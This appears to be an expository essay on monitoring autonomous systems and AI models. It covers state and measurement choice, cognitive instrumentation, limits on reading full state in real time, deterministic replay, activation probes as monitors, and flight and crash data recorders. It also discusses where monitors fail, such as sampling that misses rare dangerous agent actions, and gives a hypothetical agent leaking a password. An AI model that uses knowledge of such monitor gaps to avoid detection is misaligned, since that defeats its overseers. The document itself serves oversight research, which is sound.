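# Monitoring advanced autonomous systems with a small set of measurements: why the full state is impractical to read in real time, and how to choose what to measure

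## States, measurements and the uses of a monitor

Monitoring an autonomous system means measuring some quantities while it runs and using them to judge how it is doing. Operators have long monitored engines and power stations this way, with gauges for temperature and pressure. A machine that selects its own actions is harder to monitor because much of what determines its next action is in software, in more variables than anyone could record, transmit and interpret while it runs. Its operators therefore have to choose a small subset to read, and they may leave out a variable they need. Control engineers have long studied how small that subset can be and how to tell whether it is enough, but the question is fairly new in AI testing.

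### The system and its state

An autonomous system pursues a goal without outside control. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides this ability into self-directedness, which a machine needs to achieve goals, and self-sufficiency, which it needs to operate independently. Autonomy is different from AI. People make a machine autonomous by delegating a task to it, and AI is one way to get the task done, so a system can be autonomous without any machine learning. A system can also be autonomous only some of the time. A driverless vehicle might find its own way on clear roads but pull over when it detects a construction crew and signal a control room so that a human operator can steer it through.

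Some autonomous functions are simple enough that monitoring them poses no new problem. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, give the example of anti-lock brakes in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018). These brakes compare the reading from one well-understood sensor with a threshold, and pump or not depending on the result. The researchers worry about systems that take in many kinds of input, maintain an internal picture of the world, develop several possible actions and select one, in a process nobody can follow as a line of logical steps.

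The *state* of a system consists of the values of all the variables that, together with future inputs, determine how the system will behave. The inputs are needed because, for example, you can't predict where a car will be in a minute from its position and speed without also knowing how the driver will use the pedals. Once you know the state, knowing how the system reached it adds nothing to your forecast.

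The *state space* is the set of all states the system could be in. You can picture it as a map with one axis for each variable and the current state as a point on it. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) uses the same picture to explain why you need to know a system's current state before you can decide which way to steer it.

The example from here on is a delivery robot driving along a straight corridor. The robot has three state variables, which are its position, its speed and the temperature of its battery. Because the corridor is straight, a single number gives the position. The robot's state space is every combination of the three variables that it could reach. The robot also has a camera, which feeds a world model, the information the software stores about the robot and its surroundings. The world model feeds a planner, the software that decides what to do next, and the planner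 commands the brake.

If the world model contains an entry for a box on the floor, that entry affects when the robot brakes, so by the definition it is part of the state, just as speed is. Position, speed and battery temperature are the whole state of the robot's body alone, with brake commands treated as outside inputs. That is enough for many questions about motion, but explaining why the software issued a brake command requires including the software's variables too.

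A *measurement* is any quantity that someone reads from the system, whether a raw variable or something computed from several. The robot's position is a measurement if a wheel counter reports it. So is its average speed over the last ten metres, even if no variable in the robot holds that number. For practical reasons, the measurements may not cover every state variable. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) points out that in a system with many state variables, a sensor for each may be too expensive, and some sensors may be impossible to fit. In its example, the operators of a plant set the levels of its rods and read the power it generates. The temperature inside is also a state variable, and if the power reading doesn't reveal it, the remedy is to add a sensor that measures it directly.

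A *measurement set* is the measurements a monitor receives and how often each is taken. Position measured ten times a second and position measured once a minute are different sets. The frequency matters because a robot can hit a wall between two readings taken a minute apart.

A *monitor* is a person or program that uses measurements to judge a system while it runs. Someone watching a dashboard is a monitor, and so is a short program that compares the battery temperature with a limit. An investigator who reads the logs after a crash is not a monitor, even if the logs hold the same measurements. This definition is broader than the Department of Defense glossary's definition of "runtime monitoring", which is observing software to determine whether it satisfies or violates a correctness specification. People also want monitors to judge many things that have no written specification.

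### Perception, reasoning and selection

Sparrow and colleagues divide machine decision-making into perception, reasoning and the selection of a course of action. Perception turns raw sensor output into statements about what is there. Their example is the statement that a dog is about 12 metres away at a bearing of 117 degrees. Reasoning draws further conclusions from such statements, such as where the dog is heading. Selection is the choice of one of the available actions.

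In the delivery robot, perception turns the camera's pixels into an entry in the world model for a box ahead. The planner handles both reasoning and selection. It predicts that the robot will reach the box if it keeps its present speed, then selects braking rather than continuing.

They write "select" rather than the more usual "decide" because a machine has already made several decisions by the time it perceives anything, including whether a sensor input indicates an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are. A person looking down the corridor just sees a box, but a programmer or a training process had to settle each of those steps for the robot, and each can go wrong before anything that looks like a choice has happened. If the robot fails to brake for the box, the fault may lie in any of the three stages or in the camera, and someone watching from the corridor can't tell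 which.

The Department of Defense covers the same subject using an older military scheme, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Observing includes the sensors and the processing of their signals, and acting includes parts such as the brake. Both involve the physical world, so an outside instrument can check them. Orienting and deciding take place entirely in software. The Department lists world models and state spaces among the features that can greatly affect performance but are hard to observe and measure.

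Even with access to the world model, a tester may struggle to read it. Sparrow and colleagues expect it to look nothing like a person's picture of the same scene, so translating its contents into terms someone could check against the real corridor may itself be hard. The designers also fix in advance what kinds of value the model can hold, so a robot with no field for a wet floor cannot record one.

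The three-way division isn't always clean, as they admit, and some systems have no world model to read. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) describes one such system, NVIDIA's PilotNet, which turns live camera images into steering commands without keeping an internal representation of the terrain. It is built on a neural network, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as a large mass of numerical weights. PilotNet's developers computed which pixels were most salient to the steering output, and found that the network all but ignored the road surface and relied on features that indicate where the road isn't. This counts as a measurement under the definition above, but it took a computation over the whole network, so PilotNet is harder to measure than the delivery robot, whose modules form a tidy chain.

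### What people ask of a monitor

The measurements worth taking depend on what someone wants to know. For the robot, the questions might be these:

- What state is it in? A technician wants to know whether the battery is overheating right now.
- Why did it act as it did? The robot has stopped in an empty corridor, and someone has to find out whether the camera, the world model or the planner is to blame.
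- What will it do next? A person is about to step out of a doorway and would like to know whether the robot is going to brake.
- Will it stay within its limits? The robot must never pass a certain door, whatever its planner comes up with. Runtime assurance addresses this question by giving a simple monitor the authority to override the planner.

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, call the "why" question diagnosis, the "what next" question prediction and the question about limits bounding. They warn that an explanation suited to diagnosis may be very different from one suited to bounding. The same is true of measurements. A thermometer on the battery gives the technician all the information they need but is useless to the person in the doorway, who needs the robot's speed and its world model's entry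 for the space ahead. A set of measurements is therefore sufficient only for a stated question, and may be insufficient for the next one.

Haugh and colleagues list trust as a fourth goal, alongside diagnosis, prediction and bounding. It seems better to treat trust as depending on the other three, because no instrument can measure it directly from the machine. The Department of Defense distinguishes trust, an attitude that varies with a person's experience, training and personality, from trustworthiness, a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. A monitor can provide evidence of trustworthiness, but whether people then rely on the robot to the right degree is a separate question.

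Tate argues that "working as intended" is about process as well as results, and that testers should care whether a system does the right thing for the right reasons because the reasons carry over to situations nobody tested. On this view, a thousand trials in which the robot braked for every box may not be enough evidence without looking inside to see why it braked. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a hypothetical example of a vision component that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red. The component would pass every test that used ordinary stop signs, but it would also brake for a red van. Tate's argument assumes that testers can correctly identify the reason from what they measure. If they misidentify it, they will be confident in wrong predictions about untested situations.

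### Cognitive instrumentation

Haugh and colleagues define *cognitive instrumentation* as any measurement of the internal states of the software modules that give a system its autonomous capabilities. They compare it to measuring temperature, pressure, voltage or torque in hardware. The word "cognitive" is a metaphor, and the instruments collect values from running software.

The Department of Defense recommends that developers build tools into the system that capture data in real time, during operation as well as testing. The data may include sensor readings, the system's internal representations of its environment and how it reached its decisions. The Department also recommends that testers have ways to display the data and deliberately vary the test conditions to see how the system responds. For a delivery robot, developers would record the camera frames, the world model's entries, the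 options the planner evaluated and the brake commands, all with synchronized timestamps. Testers could then trace a missed stop to a coding error, a poor algorithm, insufficient training data or a faulty sensor.

Having the robot report its own reasons would take less work than reading its internal states. Haugh and colleagues think this is a promising line of research, but someone would have to verify the reports, and the only way to do that is to look at the internal states anyway.

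The Department of Defense acknowledges that cognitive instrumentation makes testing more complex, takes specialised engineering to build, and may produce an overwhelming volume of data. Even then, the record may not make an AI component understandable. The Department advises testers to log the decision process but acknowledges that resources for doing so are lacking. It refers them to a 2019 survey of explainable AI, a related field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people, whereas for runtime assurance the same guidebook points to a tool. To handle the volume of data, the Department recommends efficient data management and analysis, which would help testers store and search the data but wouldn't tell them which variables to log.

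There is a little experimental evidence that more information can make a human monitor perform worse. Sparrow and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Barnes (2012) in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment with help from a planning program called RoboLeader. One version of the program only notified them that it recommended a change of route. Another added the reason, such as dense fog. A third also gave the age of the information behind the reason. People and program together did best with the second version. The third led to overload and to complacency, meaning that people relied on the program too much. I wouldn't build a general rule on this, because the second and third versions differed by only one item and no version exposed anything like a raw log of internal states. But it does show that sending a human monitor everything is not necessarily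 safer.

Haugh and colleagues described the problem of choosing what to measure in 2018. A complete description of the state will generally be too complex for anyone to understand, but too small a subset of measurements won't support an explanation. They give the example of a network that recognises cats, which could be described by listing the weights in its seventeenth layer or by saying that it seems to go by the cats' ears and coloration. Testers need the second kind of description, but they have to derive it from measurements of the first kind. To do that they need what the paper calls a "minimal sufficient set of measurements", which Haugh and colleagues left to future work. Seven years later, the Department of Defense still called cognitive instrumentation an emerging solution.

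## Why the full state of a system cannot be read in time

Nobody would need a minimal set of measurements if a monitor could take in every variable. The argument that it can't has five premises:

1. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so nobody can list them or test them all.
2. Even following the single path that a system takes through its states uses bandwidth, storage and computing power.
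3. Taking a measurement can change the timing of the system.
4. A complete record of a system doesn't explain it.
5. A judgement has to arrive before the action it is about.

Each premise has an objection that limits what it proves, and some of these objections are strong enough to narrow the conclusion.

### The number of states

Suppose the delivery robot's software stores its position to the nearest centimetre along a 50-metre corridor, its speed to the nearest centimetre per second up to 2 metres per second, and its battery temperature to the nearest degree over a range of 60 degrees. This gives about 5,000 × 200 × 60, or 60 million, states. Testing one state per second would take just under two years. If the software also has a world model that divides the floor ahead into 100 squares and marks each one clear or blocked, the squares have 2^100 combinations, which brings the total to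 about 8 × 10^37 states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 2 × 10^21 years, and each additional square would double that time.

Engineers call this growth the *state-space explosion*. Sparrow and colleagues expect any attempt to list the states of an advanced autonomous system, or the paths its software could take, to fail. To test a random sample of states instead, testers would have to know how often each kind of situation will come up, and for autonomous systems they probably won't. Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to test, because it is difficult even to predict which states they could reach.

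Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, has the same problem. One standard method divides the state space into cells and works out which cells the system can move to from each one. With ten intervals per variable, three variables give 1,000 cells and 26 variables give 10^26. For a 26-variable system controlled by a neural network, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction*, trained a second network, an encoder, to compress the state into fewer numbers and carried out the proof in that smaller space.

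Compression can lose information that the proof needs. Reed and colleagues show this with a system of two variables, x and y. At each step the new x is x + y and the new y is 0.1x − y. Suppose you keep only the sum, z = x + y. The next sum will be 1.1x, but you can't work out x from z. When z is 1, the next sum is 1.1 if x is 1 and y is 0, but 0 if x is 0 and y is 1. Their method therefore tracks the whole set of values that the compressed state might take next, which keeps the proof valid. It also assumes that engineers can observe the full state when they collect data for the proof, so it helps more with analysis in advance than with monitoring.

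The exponential growth in the number of possible states is much less of an obstacle to monitoring than to testing. The robot is in only one state at a time, and reading its 100 squares takes 100 bits, not 2^100. The work of reading a state grows in proportion to the number of variables, so the exponential growth doesn't show that the full state is unreadable.

A monitor's designers can't check its verdict in every state, so it will encounter states in which nobody has tested it, and this limits how far anyone can trust it. *SYSAI for System Health Management* describes this as the usual situation for the on-board diagnosis systems of autonomous aerospace vehicles, where a false alarm or a missed fault can lead to the loss of the mission or the vehicle. Its framework uses statistical methods to search the state space for the regions where diagnosis works and for their boundaries. Engineers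 have also long worked without exhaustive tests. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the military fields systems containing energetic materials, such as explosives, after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, a rate too low to confirm by testing.

### The cost of following one path

Language models show the cost of following a single path most clearly, because the size of their internal record is easy to calculate. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called *activations*. Take a network with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, at two bytes each, that writes 50 tokens a second:

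- For each token, 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.31 MB.
- For each second, 1.31 MB × 50 = 65.5 MB.
- For each day, 65.5 MB × 86,400 = 5.7 TB.

A token is only a few characters of text, so the internal record is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the output. A service running 10,000 conversations at once would generate 655 GB of internal data a second.

The calculation counts one list of activations per layer, but a layer computes more than that. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe tools for interpreting the activations of Google's Gemma 3 language models. They trained the tools on readings from three places in every layer. If all three lists were 8,192 numbers long, the daily total for one conversation would be about 17 TB.

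According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced the tools, producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Activations may be only part of that total, which covers data of all kinds. The 80-layer network would fill 110 petabytes in one day if it handled about 19,000 conversations at once. A research team can store that much once, for text it has chosen in advance, but a company monitoring a large service would need that much new storage every day.

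Companies that run large software services faced a similar problem long before language models. In 2010, Google described Dapper, a tracing system that follows a request, such as a web search, through the many programs that handle it. High Scalability's *Paper*, an article about the system, reports that Google's clusters produced more than 1 terabyte of trace data a day from only a sample of requests. Another summary, *Dapper, A Large Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, explains that Dapper samples because storing everything would take too much storage and network traffic and would slow the applications down. Dapper adjusts the sampling rate as it runs.

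Sampling works well for finding slow programs, because a program that is slow for one request will probably be slow for thousands of others. It works much less well for safety monitoring, because if an agent takes one dangerous action in a million, a monitor that skips most actions will probably miss it.

Robots and drones also face physical limits. Sparrow and colleagues expect space, weight and electrical power to restrict the instruments that military systems can carry. Extra storage on a delivery robot would draw on the same battery as the wheels.

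A monitor can still use every activation without moving any of them off the chip. A small program on the same chip can compute a single number from all 8,192 activations in a layer and then discard them, so only that number leaves the chip. Recording the activations is also easy for one conversation, since an ordinary solid-state drive can write 65.5 MB a second, but recording and keeping thousands of conversations is expensive. An operator can instead save just the inputs and recompute the activations later, but that is too late for real-time monitoring.

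This removes most of the bandwidth problem, but the monitor then works from a reduced set of measurements, and someone has to choose the formula. If they choose badly, the number could be as uninformative as the sum of x and y above.

### How measuring changes timing

A program takes time to report its own internal values. Suppose the robot's planner runs once every 10 milliseconds and takes 8 milliseconds to finish. If engineers add code that logs every world-model entry, and logging takes another 3 milliseconds, the planner overruns its slot and the brake command goes out late. The log then records a robot that reacts more slowly than it would without logging.

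The delay from logging can also hide a fault. If two modules sometimes update the same entry in the wrong order, slowing one of them may restore the right order, so the fault disappears when someone turns on the log to look for it.

*Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, 2015) discusses this problem for drones. Monitoring programs usually get their observations through hooks that engineers insert into the code. These hooks may change the code's timing and use more of the computer's resources, and the flight software may then need to be certified again.

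The researchers put the monitor on a separate chip, a field-programmable gate array, whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The chip only reads signals, so the flight software runs as it did before. It can check rules with time limits, such as a requirement that the drone reach 600 feet within five minutes of receiving the takeoff command. It also uses a probabilistic model to work out which fault best explains the readings. The researchers demonstrated the design on flight data from NASA's Swift, an uncrewed aircraft.

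This largely answers the timing concern for signals that a separate chip can reach. A value that normally stays inside the main processor is harder to monitor, because the software may have to send it out, which again takes time.

Engineers can also plan for the instruments from the start and never remove them, so that the system people test is the one they use. Schumann and colleagues cite work by Pike and others showing that if a program meets its deadlines with some margin, engineers can prove that it will still meet them with monitors added. The robot's planner has 2 milliseconds to spare in each cycle. Instruments that fit into that time do not disturb it, but the limit restricts how many variables the software can report in each cycle.

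### A complete record without an explanation

Even if storage were free and the instruments had no effect on timing, someone would still have to make sense of the record. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much can be learned from a complete record of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the casing from some of these chips, photographed the circuits under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The group then used the reconstruction to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

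Jonas and Kording simulated a chip running the start of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation generates roughly 1.5 GB of state information a second, more than 20 times the language-model stream calculated above. They analysed the results with standard neuroscience methods, as though the chip were a brain. Because engineers know exactly how this chip works, the researchers could check whether the methods gave the right answers.

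One experiment imitated studies of brain damage. The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each into the "on" state, then checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (Those counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Each transistor in the last group helps with some elementary operation, such as adding two digits, that one game happened to depend on during startup when the others didn't. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

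Other methods also produced results that looked informative:

- Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that the researchers display has a direct role in setting it.
- A method for finding which parts of the chip influence which others correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds the values it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. For *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
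- The researchers compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, which are real features of the chip, but they gave little idea of how it computes anything.

Jonas and Kording caution against generalising too far from this, because a brain isn't a processor and they only recorded three games starting up. They think they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that knowing processors contain adders would have let them search for one. So a better theory of the system might have helped more than additional data.

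That last point makes the study a much better warning about neural networks like PilotNet than about conventional software. Electrical engineering students understand the 6502 because someone teaches them its design. If engineers wrote the delivery robot's planner by hand, they can look up what each variable means, and a complete record might well explain why the robot braked. A trained neural network has no such design to consult, because its weights came from training and nobody assigned a meaning to each activation.

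Researchers have since developed methods for networks, including the sparse autoencoder, the main tool in Gemma Scope 2. This is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from examples, and researchers hope that each pattern will match a concept a person can recognise. The largest dictionaries hold about a million patterns for one place in one layer, but researchers train the autoencoder with a target of only about 10 to 150 active at once. That leaves far fewer numbers to read than the original activations.

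The tools can't yet fully explain what has been recorded. *Gemma Scope* (2024) presents the first release, which had more than 30 million learned features in total, many of them probably overlapping, and calls the technique immature. McDougall and colleagues add that tools trained on each layer separately give an incomplete picture when the network spreads one feature over several layers.

### The deadline

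A monitor can prevent a collision only if it responds while the robot still has room to stop; a later explanation can only help an investigation. Suppose a robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, or about 1.1 metres. If its camera first detects a box 2 metres away, the robot has about 0.9 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.6 seconds. Measuring, transmitting, judging and sending the override must all fit into that time. A monitor that reaches a fairly good verdict in a tenth of a second is therefore more useful than one that takes a second to reach a perfect verdict, because the slower one would respond too late to prevent the collision.

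People are often too slow to read a system's full state in time. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines may make decisions too quickly or too far away for people to oversee them adequately, and that someone with nothing to do during normal operation may notice a problem too late. Sending people more readings may only overload them.

In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian. Early, provisional reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but taken no evasive action, and video suggested that the driver was distracted. If so, the car had made the measurement that mattered, but nobody used it in time.

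Programs react faster than people, but thorough diagnosis takes computing power. Schumann and colleagues describe systems that simulate a simplified version of the vehicle while it runs and compare the simulation with the real readings. This can be very powerful, but it needs so much computing that it is difficult to run in real time on a drone. By contrast, when they wrote in 2015, the open-source ArduPilot flight software made only basic checks on its sensor data and commands. Such checks often can't detect faults with a more complicated pattern.

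Designers can make the deadline easier to meet by doing the slow computation in advance. Schumann and colleagues give the example of ProADAPT, which diagnoses faults in a NASA testbed for aerospace electrical power systems. Before ProADAPT runs, its developers convert a probabilistic model of the testbed into a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so a diagnosis takes less than a millisecond. This method works only for faults that the model covers, so someone has to anticipate them.

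Designers can also delay some actions to give a monitor time to check them. A software agent can usually hold an email or a payment for a few seconds with little harm. A robot that needs to brake can't wait, and neither can an aircraft about to lose lift. How much a monitor can read before an action therefore depends partly on the action, even within the same system.

### What the premises establish

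Without a deadline, an operator with enough resources could overcome most of the other difficulties by storing everything, running the system slowly enough for the instruments to keep up, and spending months on the analysis. But a monitor that has to finish before each action has fixed bandwidth, computing power and time. If the state is too large to read and interpret within those limits, the monitor has to work from a smaller set of measurements.

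Whether the full state can be read in time depends on the system and the action. Anti-lock brakes have so few variables that their full state is easy to read. Faster hardware will make this possible for some larger systems, although designers will probably also use it to build systems with more variables. For trained networks, faster hardware alone won't be enough, because people also need to know what the activations mean.

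Many monitors will have to use a reduced set of measurements, but that doesn't mean the set will be sufficient. The example of x and y shows that a badly chosen set can leave the next step undetermined even in a system with two variables. Whoever chooses the measurements still has to show that they are enough to answer the question the monitor is there for.

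## What can be recorded now and reconstructed later

If a system is deterministic, its state at each step follows from its previous state and input, so s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t), where s_t is the state at step t, u_t is the input and f is the program. Anyone who saves the program, the starting state s_0 and all the inputs can run the program again and read every variable that wasn't recorded the first time. This is a serious objection to worrying about reduced measurement sets, because a variable the monitor never received may still be recoverable.

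Recording a model's text instead of its activations can greatly reduce storage. The 80-layer language model described earlier computes 65.5 MB of activations a second, but the 50 tokens it writes in that second take up about 200 bytes, at four bytes each. Over a day, that comes to 5.7 TB of activations and about 17 MB of text.

The delivery robot gains less, because its main input is video. A camera that takes ten 640 × 480 colour frames a second produces about 9.2 MB a second, or 800 GB a day, while the 100 squares of the robot's world model fit into 100 bits. Ordinary video compression would shrink the recording but alter the pixels, and the software might then detect different objects on the second run. Saving the world model directly takes much less storage than saving the inputs needed to recompute it.

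### How replay works

Engineers call this technique *deterministic replay*. It has three steps:

1. Draw a boundary around the software you want to reproduce.
2. During the original run, save everything that enters from outside the boundary, along with every event inside it that could have gone differently.
3. Run the software again from the same starting state, supplying the saved values in place of the real ones.

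*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes RR, a tool that records and replays ordinary Linux programs. RR sets its recording boundary between the program and the operating system's kernel. When the program reads a file during the original run, RR saves the data and supplies it on replay instead of opening the file again. It does the same when the program reads the processor's time counter.

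Interruptions are harder to reproduce. *Execution replay and debugging* points out that the log must record the exact moment of an interruption as well as its content. RR identifies that moment by combining the contents of the processor's registers with a count of the conditional branches the program has completed. Modern Intel processors count these branches reliably, but a count of all instructions would be unreliable because processors count some of them twice.

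For the delivery robot, a replay log would need to contain:

- the starting state, including whatever was already in the world model;
- the versions of the software and of any trained network;
- every sensor and clock reading, since a planner that ignores entries more than a second old might ignore a box if the clock gave a different time;
- the random seed, which is the number that determines a program's sequence of random numbers, and how far through the sequence the program had got;
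- the order of messages between modules, because the robot brakes one cycle later if the planner reads the world model just before the box appears in it;
- replies from outside systems, such as a lift or a remote database.

The order of events is especially hard to reproduce in programs that do several things at once. *Distributed Order Recording Techniques for Efficient Record-and-Replay of Multi-threaded Programs* (2026) reports that the scheduling of tasks within a program can change even the messages it exchanges with other programs. RR avoids much of this problem by running only one task at a time. Programs with little parallelism then take less than twice as long to run, but highly parallel programs slow down much more. RR also blocks direct access to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which most large neural networks run.

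### Replays that only look exact

A replay can match the original output and still end in a different state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran 71 failed attempts at tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing language-model agents. They executed the agents' original code and did not call the language model again. With the original experiment's declared settings, including its random seed, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test result. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised that number to 68.

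Most of the other 26 runs differed only in printed text about when login credentials would expire. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the gap shrank to four runs.

One run passed every check under both methods but ended in two different states. The agent had logged in 20 times. Each login gave it a new credential under the declared settings, but the same credential every time when the generator was reset. The researchers then added a short program that logged out with the latest credential and tried to change a playlist with the first one. This worked after the replay with declared settings but failed after the one with the reset generator, because logging out had cancelled the shared credential. The sample comes from one old version of AppWorld and one model, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Even so, anyone who wants to continue a run from a replayed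 state has to check more than the replay's output.

### Arithmetic that varies between runs

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

A GPU splits long sums among many small processors. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on what other people sent at the same time. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, even when it is set to always pick the most likely token. The rest of the text may then diverge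 too, because each token affects the ones after it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this effect as a primary reason hosted models give varying answers.

More precise arithmetic nearly removes the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Results barely varied with 32-bit numbers but varied substantially with BF16, a 16-bit format. However, 32-bit numbers take up twice as much memory, and an operator has to use them for every request in order to replay a few.

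Providers may change a hosted model without changing its name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a logging tool that saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

Developers can get around both problems by moving the boundary to exclude the model and saving the model's responses as inputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this approach, although it reports that a local model handling one request at a time replays exactly with a fixed seed. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system whose log stores each response with a fingerprint of the full request. When the same request comes up during replay, the software returns the stored response. If an investigator changes something, the agent may make a request that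 nobody recorded, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises having a rule for such cases.

This method reproduces the agent's actions but not the activations behind them. Someone with the weights can recompute the activations by feeding the recorded tokens back through the model instead of having it generate new ones. Rounding may still change the activations slightly, but it can't change the text, because the tokens are fixed. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors perform almost identically on the original activations and on those recomputed this way.

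### What activations add to a complete record

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the corresponding result for neural networks. Let O be everything a monitor can observe by the time it has to judge, A the activations, and Y what the monitor is trying to predict, such as whether an agent will leak a password. If a network with fixed weights computes A from O, so that A = f(O), then

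I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much A reveals about Y to someone who already knows O. Because A = f(O), any rule h that judges from the activations can also judge from O by computing h(f(O)). With unlimited computing power, the best monitor that uses O therefore does at least as well as the best one that uses A.

Real monitors have limited computing power. A large number determines its prime factors, so telling someone the factors adds no information, but it can save them an enormous amount of computation. Activations can help a monitor in the same way, because a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations, uses computation the network has already done. Gao notes that a small text classifier might need much more data or computing power to recover the same property. If a probe beats a text monitor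 in an experiment, that is a reason to use the probe, but it doesn't prove that the activations contain information missing from the complete inputs.

The result also depends on O being complete. If a monitor sees a conversation but not the operator's hidden instructions to the model, the activations could contain information the monitor doesn't have. If rounding depends on the other requests in a batch, those requests belong in O too. An outside auditor without the weights can't compute f even from a perfect transcript.

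### Diagnosis after the event

Replay lets investigators choose their measurements after they know what went wrong. If the delivery robot stops in an empty corridor, they can replay the run, look through the world model and find an entry for a box that wasn't there. They can then delete the entry and rerun the planner to see whether the robot would have kept going. They can also use instruments that would be too slow for a live robot, because the replayed software receives its clock readings from the log.

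Recording and replay can't stop the robot from hitting something. In the earlier example, a monitor had about 0.6 seconds to detect the danger and override the planner. Replay can't begin until the inputs exist, and reading and judging the result takes more time. A second computer could make the full state available almost at once by running a copy of the software on the same inputs as they arrive, but a person or program would still have to interpret that state within the 0.6 seconds.

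Because of the distance, spacecraft operators often have to analyze events after they happen. They also receive too little data for an exact replay, so they estimate what is missing. Rossi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Operations for Autonomy*, describe tools from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that reconstruct what a spacecraft planned, what it did and why. The tools estimate how resources changed on board, using the same models as the onboard planner. In an earlier account of the project, in *Operations for Autonomy*, Verma, Ingham and colleagues (2022) report a test in which eight scientists and operators investigated several faults on two simulated flybys of Neptune's moon Triton. The developers judged that the tools supported the necessary work, but the test was small and they had designed it themselves.

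### Flight recorders

Nobody can reconstruct a run without the necessary data, so the law sets a minimum record for some machines. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists 91 parameters in the US rules for airliners. Turbine-powered airliners built after 11 October 1991 must record the first 34, those built after 18 August 2000 the first 57, and those built after 19 August 2002 the first 88. Boeing 737s built after August 2000 must also record the last three, which concern the yaw damper and the standby rudder valve. The recorder runs from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and airlines must generally keep the latest 25 hours of data.

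The list includes both the pilots' inputs to the rudder pedals and the position of the rudder, so investigators can distinguish a wrong command from a mechanical failure. It covers software much less thoroughly, with entries for the autopilot's mode and for computer failures but none for the calculations that led to a command. An investigator would need much more than these entries to explain a command from a trained network.

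### Recording around a trigger

*Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, applies to recorders that manufacturers choose to install in cars. These recorders must record 15 items, including speed, throttle and whether the brake was on. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have a recorder that complies.

The recorder holds its latest readings in a temporary buffer. A legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, calls this step "capture" and specifies that the buffer updates at regular intervals. If a crash reaches a set severity or an airbag deploys, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory. A capacitor powers the copying in case the crash cuts off the battery.

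The buffer has to reach back far enough to include the cause. NHTSA's rule originally required five seconds of data before a crash, at two readings a second. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that this was often too short to show when a driver began to swerve. They estimated that recordings missed that moment in 88% of road departures, 80% of rear-end collisions and 64% of intersection crashes. They calculated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of the cases they studied. NHTSA therefore changed the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which is 20 times as many readings. But steering data remain optional, even though the old recorders missed the start of steering most often.

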